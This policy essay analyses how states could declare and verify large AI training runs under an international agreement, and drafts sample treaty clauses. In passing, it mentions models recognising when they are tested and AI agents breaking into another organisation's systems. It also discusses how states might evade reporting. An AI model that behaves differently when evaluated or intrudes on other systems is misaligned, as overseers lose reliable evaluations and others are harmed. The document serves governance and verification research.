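This arrangement would help a government find out when a private company starts training. It works best when the developer rents its chips. Google trains models in its own data centres, so Google would be checking its own paperwork. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges. If developers notify only their own governments, those governments would still have to pass the notices on to other states.

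*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty is mainly a ban. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example used 18 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used three times the limit.

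The draft also has the most detailed reporting duties of any of these proposals. It measures groups of chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| What a state reports | When | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10²² FLOP | Before it starts | All training code and data, and the estimated FLOP |
| Small, pre-approved changes to that run | When the developer makes them | The change |
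| A run above the thresholds that the state discovers | No deadline given | The run, which must stop until the treaty's technical body approves it |
| Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections |
| A planned transfer of AI chips | At least 14 days before | The transfer, which the technical body must approve |
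| Research that the treaty permits but controls | No fixed interval | Access for the technical body to review the work |
| A reply to another state's concern | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days | An explanation |

The reports go to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. The draft doesn't promise other parties the same access. A training run above 10²² FLOP can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing. They also check that the developer uses only training methods from an approved list. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during and after training, and may order a pause.

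The draft sets no minimum notice for a training run and doesn't need one, because the inspectors can take as long as they like. A regime that only collected declarations would need a minimum, such as the 48 hours' notice START required before a prototype missile left the factory, because a developer could otherwise report a run just before starting it.

Demanding all code and data would also worsen the trade-off between transparency and security, because it would expose most of what a rival needs to build the same model, whereas START's notice gave a missile's dimensions and weight. To limit this exposure, the draft provides for supervised access and forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices. It also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though these may hold the models that other states most want to know about. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence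 agencies may not want any monitoring at all.

The treaty would let the United States or China veto inspections of suspected secret sites on its own territory, a weakness that drafters should avoid. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus, and those two countries are its initial members. If one vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its intelligence agencies and might reasonably treat the veto as a sign of guilt, but inspectors could not enter the site.

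The main articles don't require separate notice when a permitted model enters service, but an appendix includes such a step. It sketches how the United States and China might build up to the full treaty. At the second stage, they would warn each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Each year they would also exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not its parameters or algorithms. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path, without recommending it. The warnings and reports are the part of their work that most resembles existing transparency regimes, and a government that rejects the ban could still accept them.

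### Is a report before training worth having?

The best argument for requiring states to report early is that fewer options remain once a dangerous model exists. Other states can ask for a halt before training begins. Scher and colleagues argue that after training, controls have to cover every use of the model as well as the training of new ones. They think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They also note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and conclude that limits should be cautious.

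That uncertainty also makes the declaration less informative. If the developer can't say what the model will be able to do, other states learn the training run's size, location and date, but not whether they should be alarmed. A report at deployment can include test results, though models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results less reliable. Early notice is therefore more useful for starting discussions between states than for judging a threat, and a second report after testing would add a good deal of information.

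The FLOP threshold also wears out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

so a run that the draft now bans would fall to the level at which nobody has to report it. A single invention can use up part of that period at once. By the same estimate, the design behind modern language models, called the transformer, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress.

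Some proposed agreements would restrict research into more efficient methods and chips, so they would police science as well as training runs. A regime that only requires reporting could take the easier step of lowering its threshold regularly. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell to a third of its level each year would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. The regime would then cover many more developers, including universities and small companies with no dangerous plans, and would need people to read all their reports.

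### Schemes that cover both stages

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation would come under oversight, and auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Compared with the draft superintelligence treaty, this would give governments less certainty that nobody will build a dangerous model, but it would require much less of them because most development could continue.

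In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and partners, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave the choice of rule open and ask how states could check compliance. States would confidentially declare who owns large groups of AI chips and what the chips are doing, such as training or running a model. "Large" means thousands of chips working for several months. One example rule would require tests of whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction. If it did, the developer would have to reduce the risk before deploying the model widely. Checking this rule requires information from both development and deployment, because the tests are worth little if the developer can deploy a different model from the one tested.

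Declaring ownership is less sensitive than declaring use, but it reveals where the data centres are to an adversary. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the danger of attack. Deterrence works less well for a weaker state, as the 2025 attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites showed.

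*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also covers how states could check each other. Baker and colleagues take from it the option of physically isolating volunteer auditors, so that they can study a secret model without carrying its secrets out.

The verification studies share contributors, so their agreement that chips are the best thing to monitor is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty, and Miles Brundage, who worked on the RAND paper, also co-wrote the Oxford study. Both took part, with Baker and Harack, in the expert roundtable that informed the UN brief. The physical argument for monitoring chips is strong, but a drafter should also consult people outside this group, especially those who design chips or run data centres.

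### What other states could check

A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. If a state accurately declares three training runs, other states still need to know whether there was a fourth. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish checking declared activity from searching for undeclared activity.

To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat random parts of the training on chips they trust and see whether they get roughly the same results. To look for undeclared runs in a known data centre, they could measure its power use and see whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Finding a secret data centre takes chip sales records, satellite images, informers or spies.

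A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false description, a 70% chance of catching a hidden run in a known data centre and a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. The government will build the secret data centre, so inspectors will have about a 30% chance of catching it. Raising the chance of catching false descriptions to 99% would not change that.

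| | Declared training run | Declared deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the description accurate?** | Repeat random parts of the training | Repeat a sample of the model's answers; test the public version if there is one |
| **Is anything missing?** | Account for the chips' time in known data centres; search for secret ones | The same, but small deployments can hide within the margin of error |
| **What might reveal an omission?** | Chip purchases, power use, staff | Public release or visible effects; for internal use, mainly staff |
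| **What sensitive material is involved?** | Code, training data and parameters | Parameters, and users' questions, which may include medical or classified information |

Checking AI at deployment can be easier because anyone can use a public chatbot, but Baker and colleagues point out that testing public models would miss those a state uses privately, for example to run a disinformation campaign, mount cyber attacks or speed up its own AI research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer version. Tests of a finished model also don't reveal how the developer trained it.

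A rule covering only training would be easier to check than one covering both training and deployment, because inspectors would only have to distinguish training from other work, not verify what every deployed model was doing. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running existing models. However, the distinction is becoming less clear because developers increasingly use models to generate training data for the next one, and this work looks like deployment from outside.

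Secret data centres are the hardest problem for a training rule. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the work scales up without losses, 1,000 would take

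730 days × 16 / 1,000 ≈ 12 days

and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. A state that can't reliably find a site with 1,000 chips can't be sure that its rivals are declaring every run of that size. A declaration regime can tolerate this better than a ban can, because most of the value of a true declaration survives if someone else hides a run.

### How long the checks would take to build

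States could start with interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work, which rely on people and need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's paper on its Gemini models named 1,254, so a government hiding a large training run would have to keep many people quiet. This advantage is shrinking. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation would reduce the number of people involved, and AI has since taken over much more of the work.

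A register of large data centres could also be introduced early. The draft superintelligence treaty allows 120 days for one, and Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest sites in days or weeks. Devices that monitor chips from outside, such as power meters and taps on network cables, would take longer. Precise monitoring might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack of computers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Researchers also haven't solved all the problems of interpreting the readings.

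Building the checks into the chips would give the clearest view, but it is also the most uncertain option. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, expect it to take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state that fears being caught. Less secure versions might take months. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips or modify old ones. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

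Security features in chips have a poor record, though the optimistic estimates may still prove right. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for protecting confidential computation. Governments would also be relying on these features to withstand each other's intelligence agencies, which have far more resources than the independent researchers who usually find such flaws.

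AI could speed up the checking. An AI auditor could examine a secret model, report whether it complied with the rules, and then have its memory erased, which can't be done to a human inspector. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this. As of late 2026, reliability is the bigger doubt, since neither side would want an auditor that behaved like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

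A large training run can finish in two months, so states need to start building the means to verify declarations before a run is disputed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with self-reporting and records cryptographically protected against later changes, then adding hardware checks as they mature. In the first years, other states would therefore rely mainly on the declaring state's word, information from its employees and their own intelligence.

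### Why AI in mobile weapons is harder

Almost all of these methods assume a large data centre that stays in one place. A drone or an armoured vehicle can carry its model on a small chip and run it without a network connection, so inspectors have no shared cable to tap or building to watch. An inspector may not be able to tell from the outside whether a vehicle steers itself, and the army can install different software an hour after the inspector leaves. States would be even less willing to accept a monitoring device inside the weapon, because it might reveal the weapon's position or give an enemy a way to disable it.

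The training run may also be too small to notice. Suppose a model that recognises vehicles in camera images takes 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s would train it in less than two hours. Baker and colleagues limit their study to large-scale computing and acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses.

The draft superintelligence treaty would let its technical body exempt safe activities such as work on self-driving vehicles, possibly even for training runs above the treaty's main limit. This makes commercial sense, but software that steers a lorry over rough ground could also steer a military vehicle.

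For such weapons, states can rely only on measures like Miotto's: demonstrations, descriptions of doctrine and prompt explanations of accidents. Other states could check these only loosely. They might notice a weapon in combat doing something its owner had said it could not do, but by then the declaration would have failed to warn them.

### What governments wanted in late 2026

Britain has made the most ambitious recent proposal by a government. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

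The disclosure element comes closest to a declaration. It would require a report when a danger is discovered or an accident happens, which could be at any stage between training and deployment. If the negotiators include accidents during testing, it would cover events like OpenAI's break-in. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so to get warning of a new model, the negotiators would have to add a duty to report training runs or the start of internal use.

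The G20 is a sensible forum in one respect, because both the United States and China belong to it. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. That order is risky because Britain could promise other states disclosures that it has no specific power to obtain from its own companies.

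The United States has shown little interest in sharing this kind of information with rivals. Its 2026 framework gives American officials early access to models but contains no commitments to other governments. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position doesn't rule out a direct exchange of notices with China, which would not need an international body.

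American chip policy could also complicate the UN advisers' idea of using computing suppliers as checkers. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Both this rule and the advisers' scheme require suppliers to know who their customers are. But China has reason to see those suppliers as helping to enforce American export controls, and may not trust them to verify its training runs.

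In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This fits the human-oversight part of the British proposal. Their commitment includes no declarations or inspections, so neither country has to tell the other where it uses AI in its nuclear forces.

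## Drafting a declaration rule for AI, with a worked example

A rule for declaring AI models has to specify what states report, above what size, when, in how much detail and to whom, and how they update and correct their reports. Each decision limits the options for the next. For example, if states declare only finished models, no deadline can make them declare a model before training it.

### Runs, models or data centres

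A state could declare its training runs, its finished models or the data centres where developers train them. Finished models are the easiest to identify, but declarations of them come latest.

Training runs give earlier notice, though they make up a small part of a developer's work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went on the final training runs that produced its released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released.

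A register of data centres would cover all of this work without showing what any of it was for. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips. Roughly half of the company's computing that year went to research and training. If half of those chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP every 3.3 days. One undeclared run of that size would use less than 1% of a year's computing for research and training, so inspectors comparing the company's declared work with its power use could easily miss it.

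The best arrangement is probably to declare runs, keep a simple register of data centres as a check, and give each model a reference number that it keeps from the first notice onwards. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the developer would supply the data on the run and the data centre's owner the data on the chips. Other states could compare the two accounts, much as they compare exports with imports under the UN Register. If a developer in one state rents chips in another, both states should report the run under the same number.

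### The size threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Only three set a level of total training compute above which a run needs a licence or monitoring. One sets this level at 10²² FLOP and the other two at 10²⁵, a thousand times higher.

Two proposals would also ban computing above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in one and 10²⁰ in the other. A speed limit guarantees warning time. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. A threshold on total FLOP doesn't guarantee warning time, because a developer with enough chips can pass it in a few hours. A regime that only requires reporting can't impose a speed limit, but it can require states to register fast data centres before anyone plans a run in them.

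Any fixed threshold will become outdated in two ways. Training runs are growing, so more models will pass it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Better methods also let some very capable models stay below the threshold. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. That run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Magic then scaled up tenfold, and the resulting model beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. Even the larger run was well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

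A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI may have applied two years of accumulated research at once, in which case the pace might not last (*gw's Shortform*). Whether or not the pace lasts, a FLOP threshold chosen in 2025 is already a worse guide to ability than it was then.

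Perplexity can't trigger a notice before training, because there is no model to measure yet. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own private code, so states would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on. Perplexity would be more useful in a report on the finished model.

A rule requiring developers to report only training runs larger than their previous record would also fail, because it would not have covered GPT-5. OpenAI trained that model with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

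Another option is to add a financial test to spare small companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory testing before release for models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers have AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to a summary by besthub.dev. Such a test may suit a national law but would be awkward in a treaty, because a government laboratory has no revenue. It might also exempt companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu studied. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept a rule that covered mainly American companies.

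A sensible starting threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, because companies that sell large models in the EU already have to track whether their models reach it. The threshold should then fall automatically unless the parties agree otherwise. If lowering it required consensus, a single state could block the change, as Russia did with reform of the Vienna Document.

The rule also needs a counting method. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that the EU's guidelines let a developer estimate compute from the chips it uses or from the model's design. The chip method depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a run has used 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer reports 35%, the reported total drops to 8.75 × 10²⁵, below a threshold of 10²⁶. A drafter should require both counts and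 an explanation of any large difference. The text should also state that low-precision operations count in full, because many chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit.

### The trigger and the deadline

The start of training is a good trigger if the rule defines it. Developers run many small trials before a large run, so they could otherwise argue for weeks about which computation started the training. One workable definition is the first computation whose results the developer keeps in the model.

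Thirty days' notice gives other states time to ask questions and get answers. The developer loses some flexibility, but it can use its chips for experiments while it waits. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste between $108 million and $216 million, at the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour that Denain and Wu assume.

The same deadline would be unreasonable for small runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so the developer would wait a hundred times as long as the run takes. States could instead report the number of such runs every three months.

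Declared dates will slip. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August 2026 after finding security risks in its next model, Astra. In November, Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A rule should require a short amendment when a date changes but attach no penalty to the change, because a penalty would give a developer that finds a danger halfway through a training run a reason to keep going.

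### Contents and readers

A first notice needs to identify the developer, the approximate size of the run, the start date and the data centres. More precise figures can reveal more than a state meant to disclose. If a state reports 10²⁶ FLOP with start and end dates 29 days apart, a rival can divide the total by the time and get 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that means about 100,000 H100-class chips, which shows how much computing power the state can assign to one project. Reporting a tenfold band, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a start date without an end date would hide most of this.

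Test results belong in a later report, since they don't exist when training starts. In that report, the developer should also disclose whether it trained the model on another model's output, because a company can copy much of a leading model's ability this way with comparatively little compute.

Notices could go to the public, to every party, to an international body or only to a direct rival. Publication lets journalists and former employees spot mistakes, but it gives the information to competing companies. A confidential exchange between governments is easier to agree on, and the United States and China may soon have a channel for one. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. A two-country exchange would leave out smaller states even though an accident could affect them just as badly, so they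 have good reason to press to receive at least the incident reports.

### Updates and corrections

A developer should file a new report when its *total* further training since the last report exceeds a set share of the model's original training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, adds 3% of that amount every month, and must report when it exceeds a limit of 10%. It would report after the fourth, eighth and twelfth updates. If the limit applied to each update separately, the developer would never have to report, even though it adds 36% in a year.

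Even the cumulative rule will miss some important changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that substantial danger will come from further training and from the use of existing models. A brief report every six months, whatever the amount of training, would limit how long such changes could go unreported.

Honest errors will be common because developers estimate FLOP in advance. A state should be able to correct a figure without admitting a breach if it does so before another state asks about it. Without that condition, a government could file a low figure and "correct" it only when someone noticed. The original entry should stay on the record so other states can see whether a government's errors are always in the same direction.

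### A hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP

The following case is invented. A company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The length of the run is

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Training starts on 5 January 2031 and ends around 3 February. Total compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP on 7 January. After further work and testing, staff start using the model on 1 March, and the company releases it on 1 June.

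The table compares four rules, assuming that the company reports on the last permitted day and that its government forwards the report immediately. A minus sign means the report comes after the event.

| Rule | Date of report | Days before training | Days before internal use | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the day of release | 1 June 2031 | −147 | −92 | 0 |
| Annual plan, due 15 December | 15 December 2030 | 21 | 76 | 168 |
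| Notice within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 January 2031 | −16 | 39 | 131 |
| Notice 30 days before training | 6 December 2030 | 30 | 85 | 177 |

The annual plan works almost as well as the 30-day notice, but only because the company had made its decision by 15 December. If the company decided on 20 December and still started training on 5 January, the run would first appear in the plan filed on 15 December 2031, 289 days after internal use began and 197 days after release. Under the 30-day rule, a company that decided on 20 December would have to delay training until 19 January.

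Such a gap is realistic. According to *GPT 6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, OpenAI started training GPT-6 Astra around January 2026 and released it on 3 September. A company can therefore plan, train and release a leading model between one December filing and the next.

If notice is due within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, other states receive it when the hypothetical run is more than half finished. They still have 39 days before anyone uses the model, which is enough time to ask about safeguards or speed up security fixes, but they have lost most of their chance to influence the training.

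The longest warning of internal use in the table is 85 days. A comparable rule for a fighter aircraft could give fifteen years. Another state can't build a rival model from nothing in 85 days, but it could train one if it already has a large cluster.

### Larger clusters and larger runs

In 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP is a fairly modest training run for a leading developer. Epoch AI's mid-year figures listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It shows that 200,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Another forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects about 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028.

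Public estimates of training time also differ. According to the user gw, outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months, while the dates in *GPT 6* imply about six months for Astra's initial training. The developers know the true figures, and a declaration would show other governments which estimate was closer.

The next table varies the size of the run and the number of chips. All the runs start on the same day and have 40% utilisation. The 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip.

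| Run | Chips | Length of run | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Training left when the two-week notice is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days | 246 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 700,000 | 4 days | 1 hour | None; the run ended 10 days earlier |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 200,000 | 94 days | 1.7 hours | 79 days |

The 700,000 chips correspond to the largest data centre in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses. A company using the whole site could finish the hypothetical run in less than a week and file its notice ten days later without breaking the rules. Finishing before the notice is due becomes possible at about 186,000 chips, where the last 90% of the run takes exactly two weeks.

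The two-week rule works much better for the largest runs, because they take months. It is weakest for runs slightly above the threshold on very large clusters, where a developer could produce several new models in a month. Notice before training gives at least 30 days' warning in every row.

Training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and discusses an end to that trend after 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips or by spreading a run across several clusters. The rule therefore has to count a model's total FLOP across all sites and countries. Otherwise a company could split a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP between four data centres and stay below the threshold at each.

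The length of the run also depends on utilisation, which Denain and Wu assume is 15% to 35% for initial training on the chips in their study. At those rates, the hypothetical run would take 33 to 77 days.

### More compute for further training

Much further training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. This method uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. The calculation below uses 10%, so each FLOP takes four times as long as in the hypothetical.

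If a share *s* of the 10²⁶ FLOP goes to reinforcement learning on the same chips, training takes

29 days × (1 + 3*s*)

With 10% of the compute, training takes 38 days and ends in mid-February. With half, it takes 72 days and ends on 18 March, more than two weeks after staff started using the model.

Staff can use an early version of a model while training continues, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. A rule that required a report on "the completed model" would let the company in the example wait until 18 March or later, so the rule should refer to the first use of *any* version.

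The share of compute used for reinforcement learning also affects whether the rule covers the model. If the share is half, the initial run uses only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would then fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that counted only initial training, even though the company still used 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

### How each rule fails

| Evasion | Rules it defeats | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
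| Calling the model research for years | Release-day reporting, and any other rule that exempts research | Products or published results that depend on the model; the same model still running months after its tests ended |
| Using the model without releasing it | Release-day reporting | More chips running models than customers need; unusually fast progress; staff accounts |
| Making many small updates | All four, if they ignore updates or measure each one separately | Rising test scores with no new report |
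| Training under a military exemption | All four | Chip purchases that exceed registered capacity; a large data centre with no known tenant |
| Filing a false report | All four | FLOP counts that disagree; records from the chip owner; a defector or leak |

The research label is hard to police because most computing at an AI company is research. A drafter can avoid most disputes over the label by requiring notice before training, whatever its purpose. The label then matters only for the report on use. A status report every six months would require the government to state each time that the model was still under test, so it would have to repeat any lie and keep it consistent with what employees knew.

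When a company uses a model without releasing it, the best witnesses are people working inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, covering training methods as well as finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. They could confirm the date staff started relying on a model. The company currently admits them voluntarily, and they have no obligations to other governments, so a treaty would have to require them to report to someone.

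Outsiders can check a data centre's capacity more easily than its use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An estimate like this could expose a register entry that was wrong by a factor of five.

False FLOP figures are also hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI puts the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that spans the hypothetical threshold of 10²⁶. A model that seems too good for its declared compute used to be a warning sign, but after results like Magic's it may only mean that the developer has found a better method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing regimes it examined, including the EU's, has an independent technical way to check that reported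 compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A new treaty would initially have the same weakness.

### Sample clauses for a staged rule

The clauses below keep the early report from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues but drop the need for inspectors' approval. They require more information as the model gets closer to use, as Britain's draft rules do for changes to nuclear facilities.

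1. *Scope.* Each Party shall declare every training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP that takes place on its territory or that a developer based there carries out. All training that contributes to the model counts towards the total, wherever it takes place and whatever its purpose. The threshold halves each year unless the Parties agree otherwise.

2. *Before training.* At least 30 days before the run starts, the Party shall report the developer, the start date, the tenfold FLOP band and the data centres. A run starts with the first computation whose results the developer keeps in the model. If a smaller run is going to exceed the threshold, the developer shall pause it until 30 days after the report.

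3. *Before use.* At least seven days before anyone relies on any version of the model for work other than testing it, the Party shall report the date, the FLOP used so far under both counting methods, and a summary of tests for dangerous abilities. It shall report again at least seven days before release.

4. *Updates.* The Party shall file a new report once further training since the last report exceeds 10% of the FLOP then declared. It shall also report every six months whether the model is under test, in use or deleted.

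5. *Incidents and errors.* The Party shall report within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered another organisation's computers without permission, including during a test. It shall correct any error, and report any change of date, within seven days of learning of it. A correction made before another Party asks is not a breach.

6. *Data centres.* Every three months, each Party shall list the data centres on its territory with a theoretical speed above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, with the owner, nearest town and capacity of each. It shall also give the number of training runs between one tenth of the threshold and the threshold.

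7. *Secrecy.* No Party shall publish another's reports or pass them to a developer. For work by or for its armed forces or intelligence services, a Party may limit its reports under clauses 2 to 4 to a reference number, the FLOP band and the dates.

In the hypothetical, the first report is due on 6 December 2030, the report on internal use on 22 February 2031 and the report on release on 25 May. The limit in clause 6 is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. An unlisted data centre just below that limit, running at 40% utilisation, would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could get there faster without using a listed data centre only by linking several small sites or hiding a large one.

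### The cost in secrecy

A rival can learn from a Clause 2 notice when a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be. Thieves can also learn roughly when there will be something to steal. A government could reduce the risk of theft by tightening security at the data centre before it files the notice.

The notice doesn't disclose the developer's methods, which are probably worth more. As Denain and Wu point out, if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Knowing that a run will start on 5 January does little to help a competitor reproduce it.

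OpenAI has already chosen to publish the perplexity of 13 of its models, which reveals more than a short notice would. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Companies may therefore accept a short notice more readily than governments expect. But OpenAI chose when to publish and can stop whenever it likes, and a treaty would remove both choices.

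The test summary in clause 3 is riskier to disclose. If it shows that a model can find serious flaws in common software, other states learn that they should fix their systems, but also that such a model is possible and worth building. To limit this risk, the summary could give only a level of concern for each danger, without the tasks or scores.

Clause 7 is the most likely to prevent an agreement. Even three bare facts would show that an army is training a large model and when it expects to have it, and a state that counted on surprise would refuse to agree. As a fallback, each state could report its military training runs once a year as a single number. Rivals would then know that such work existed, but they might not get the number until a year after the first of those models came into use.
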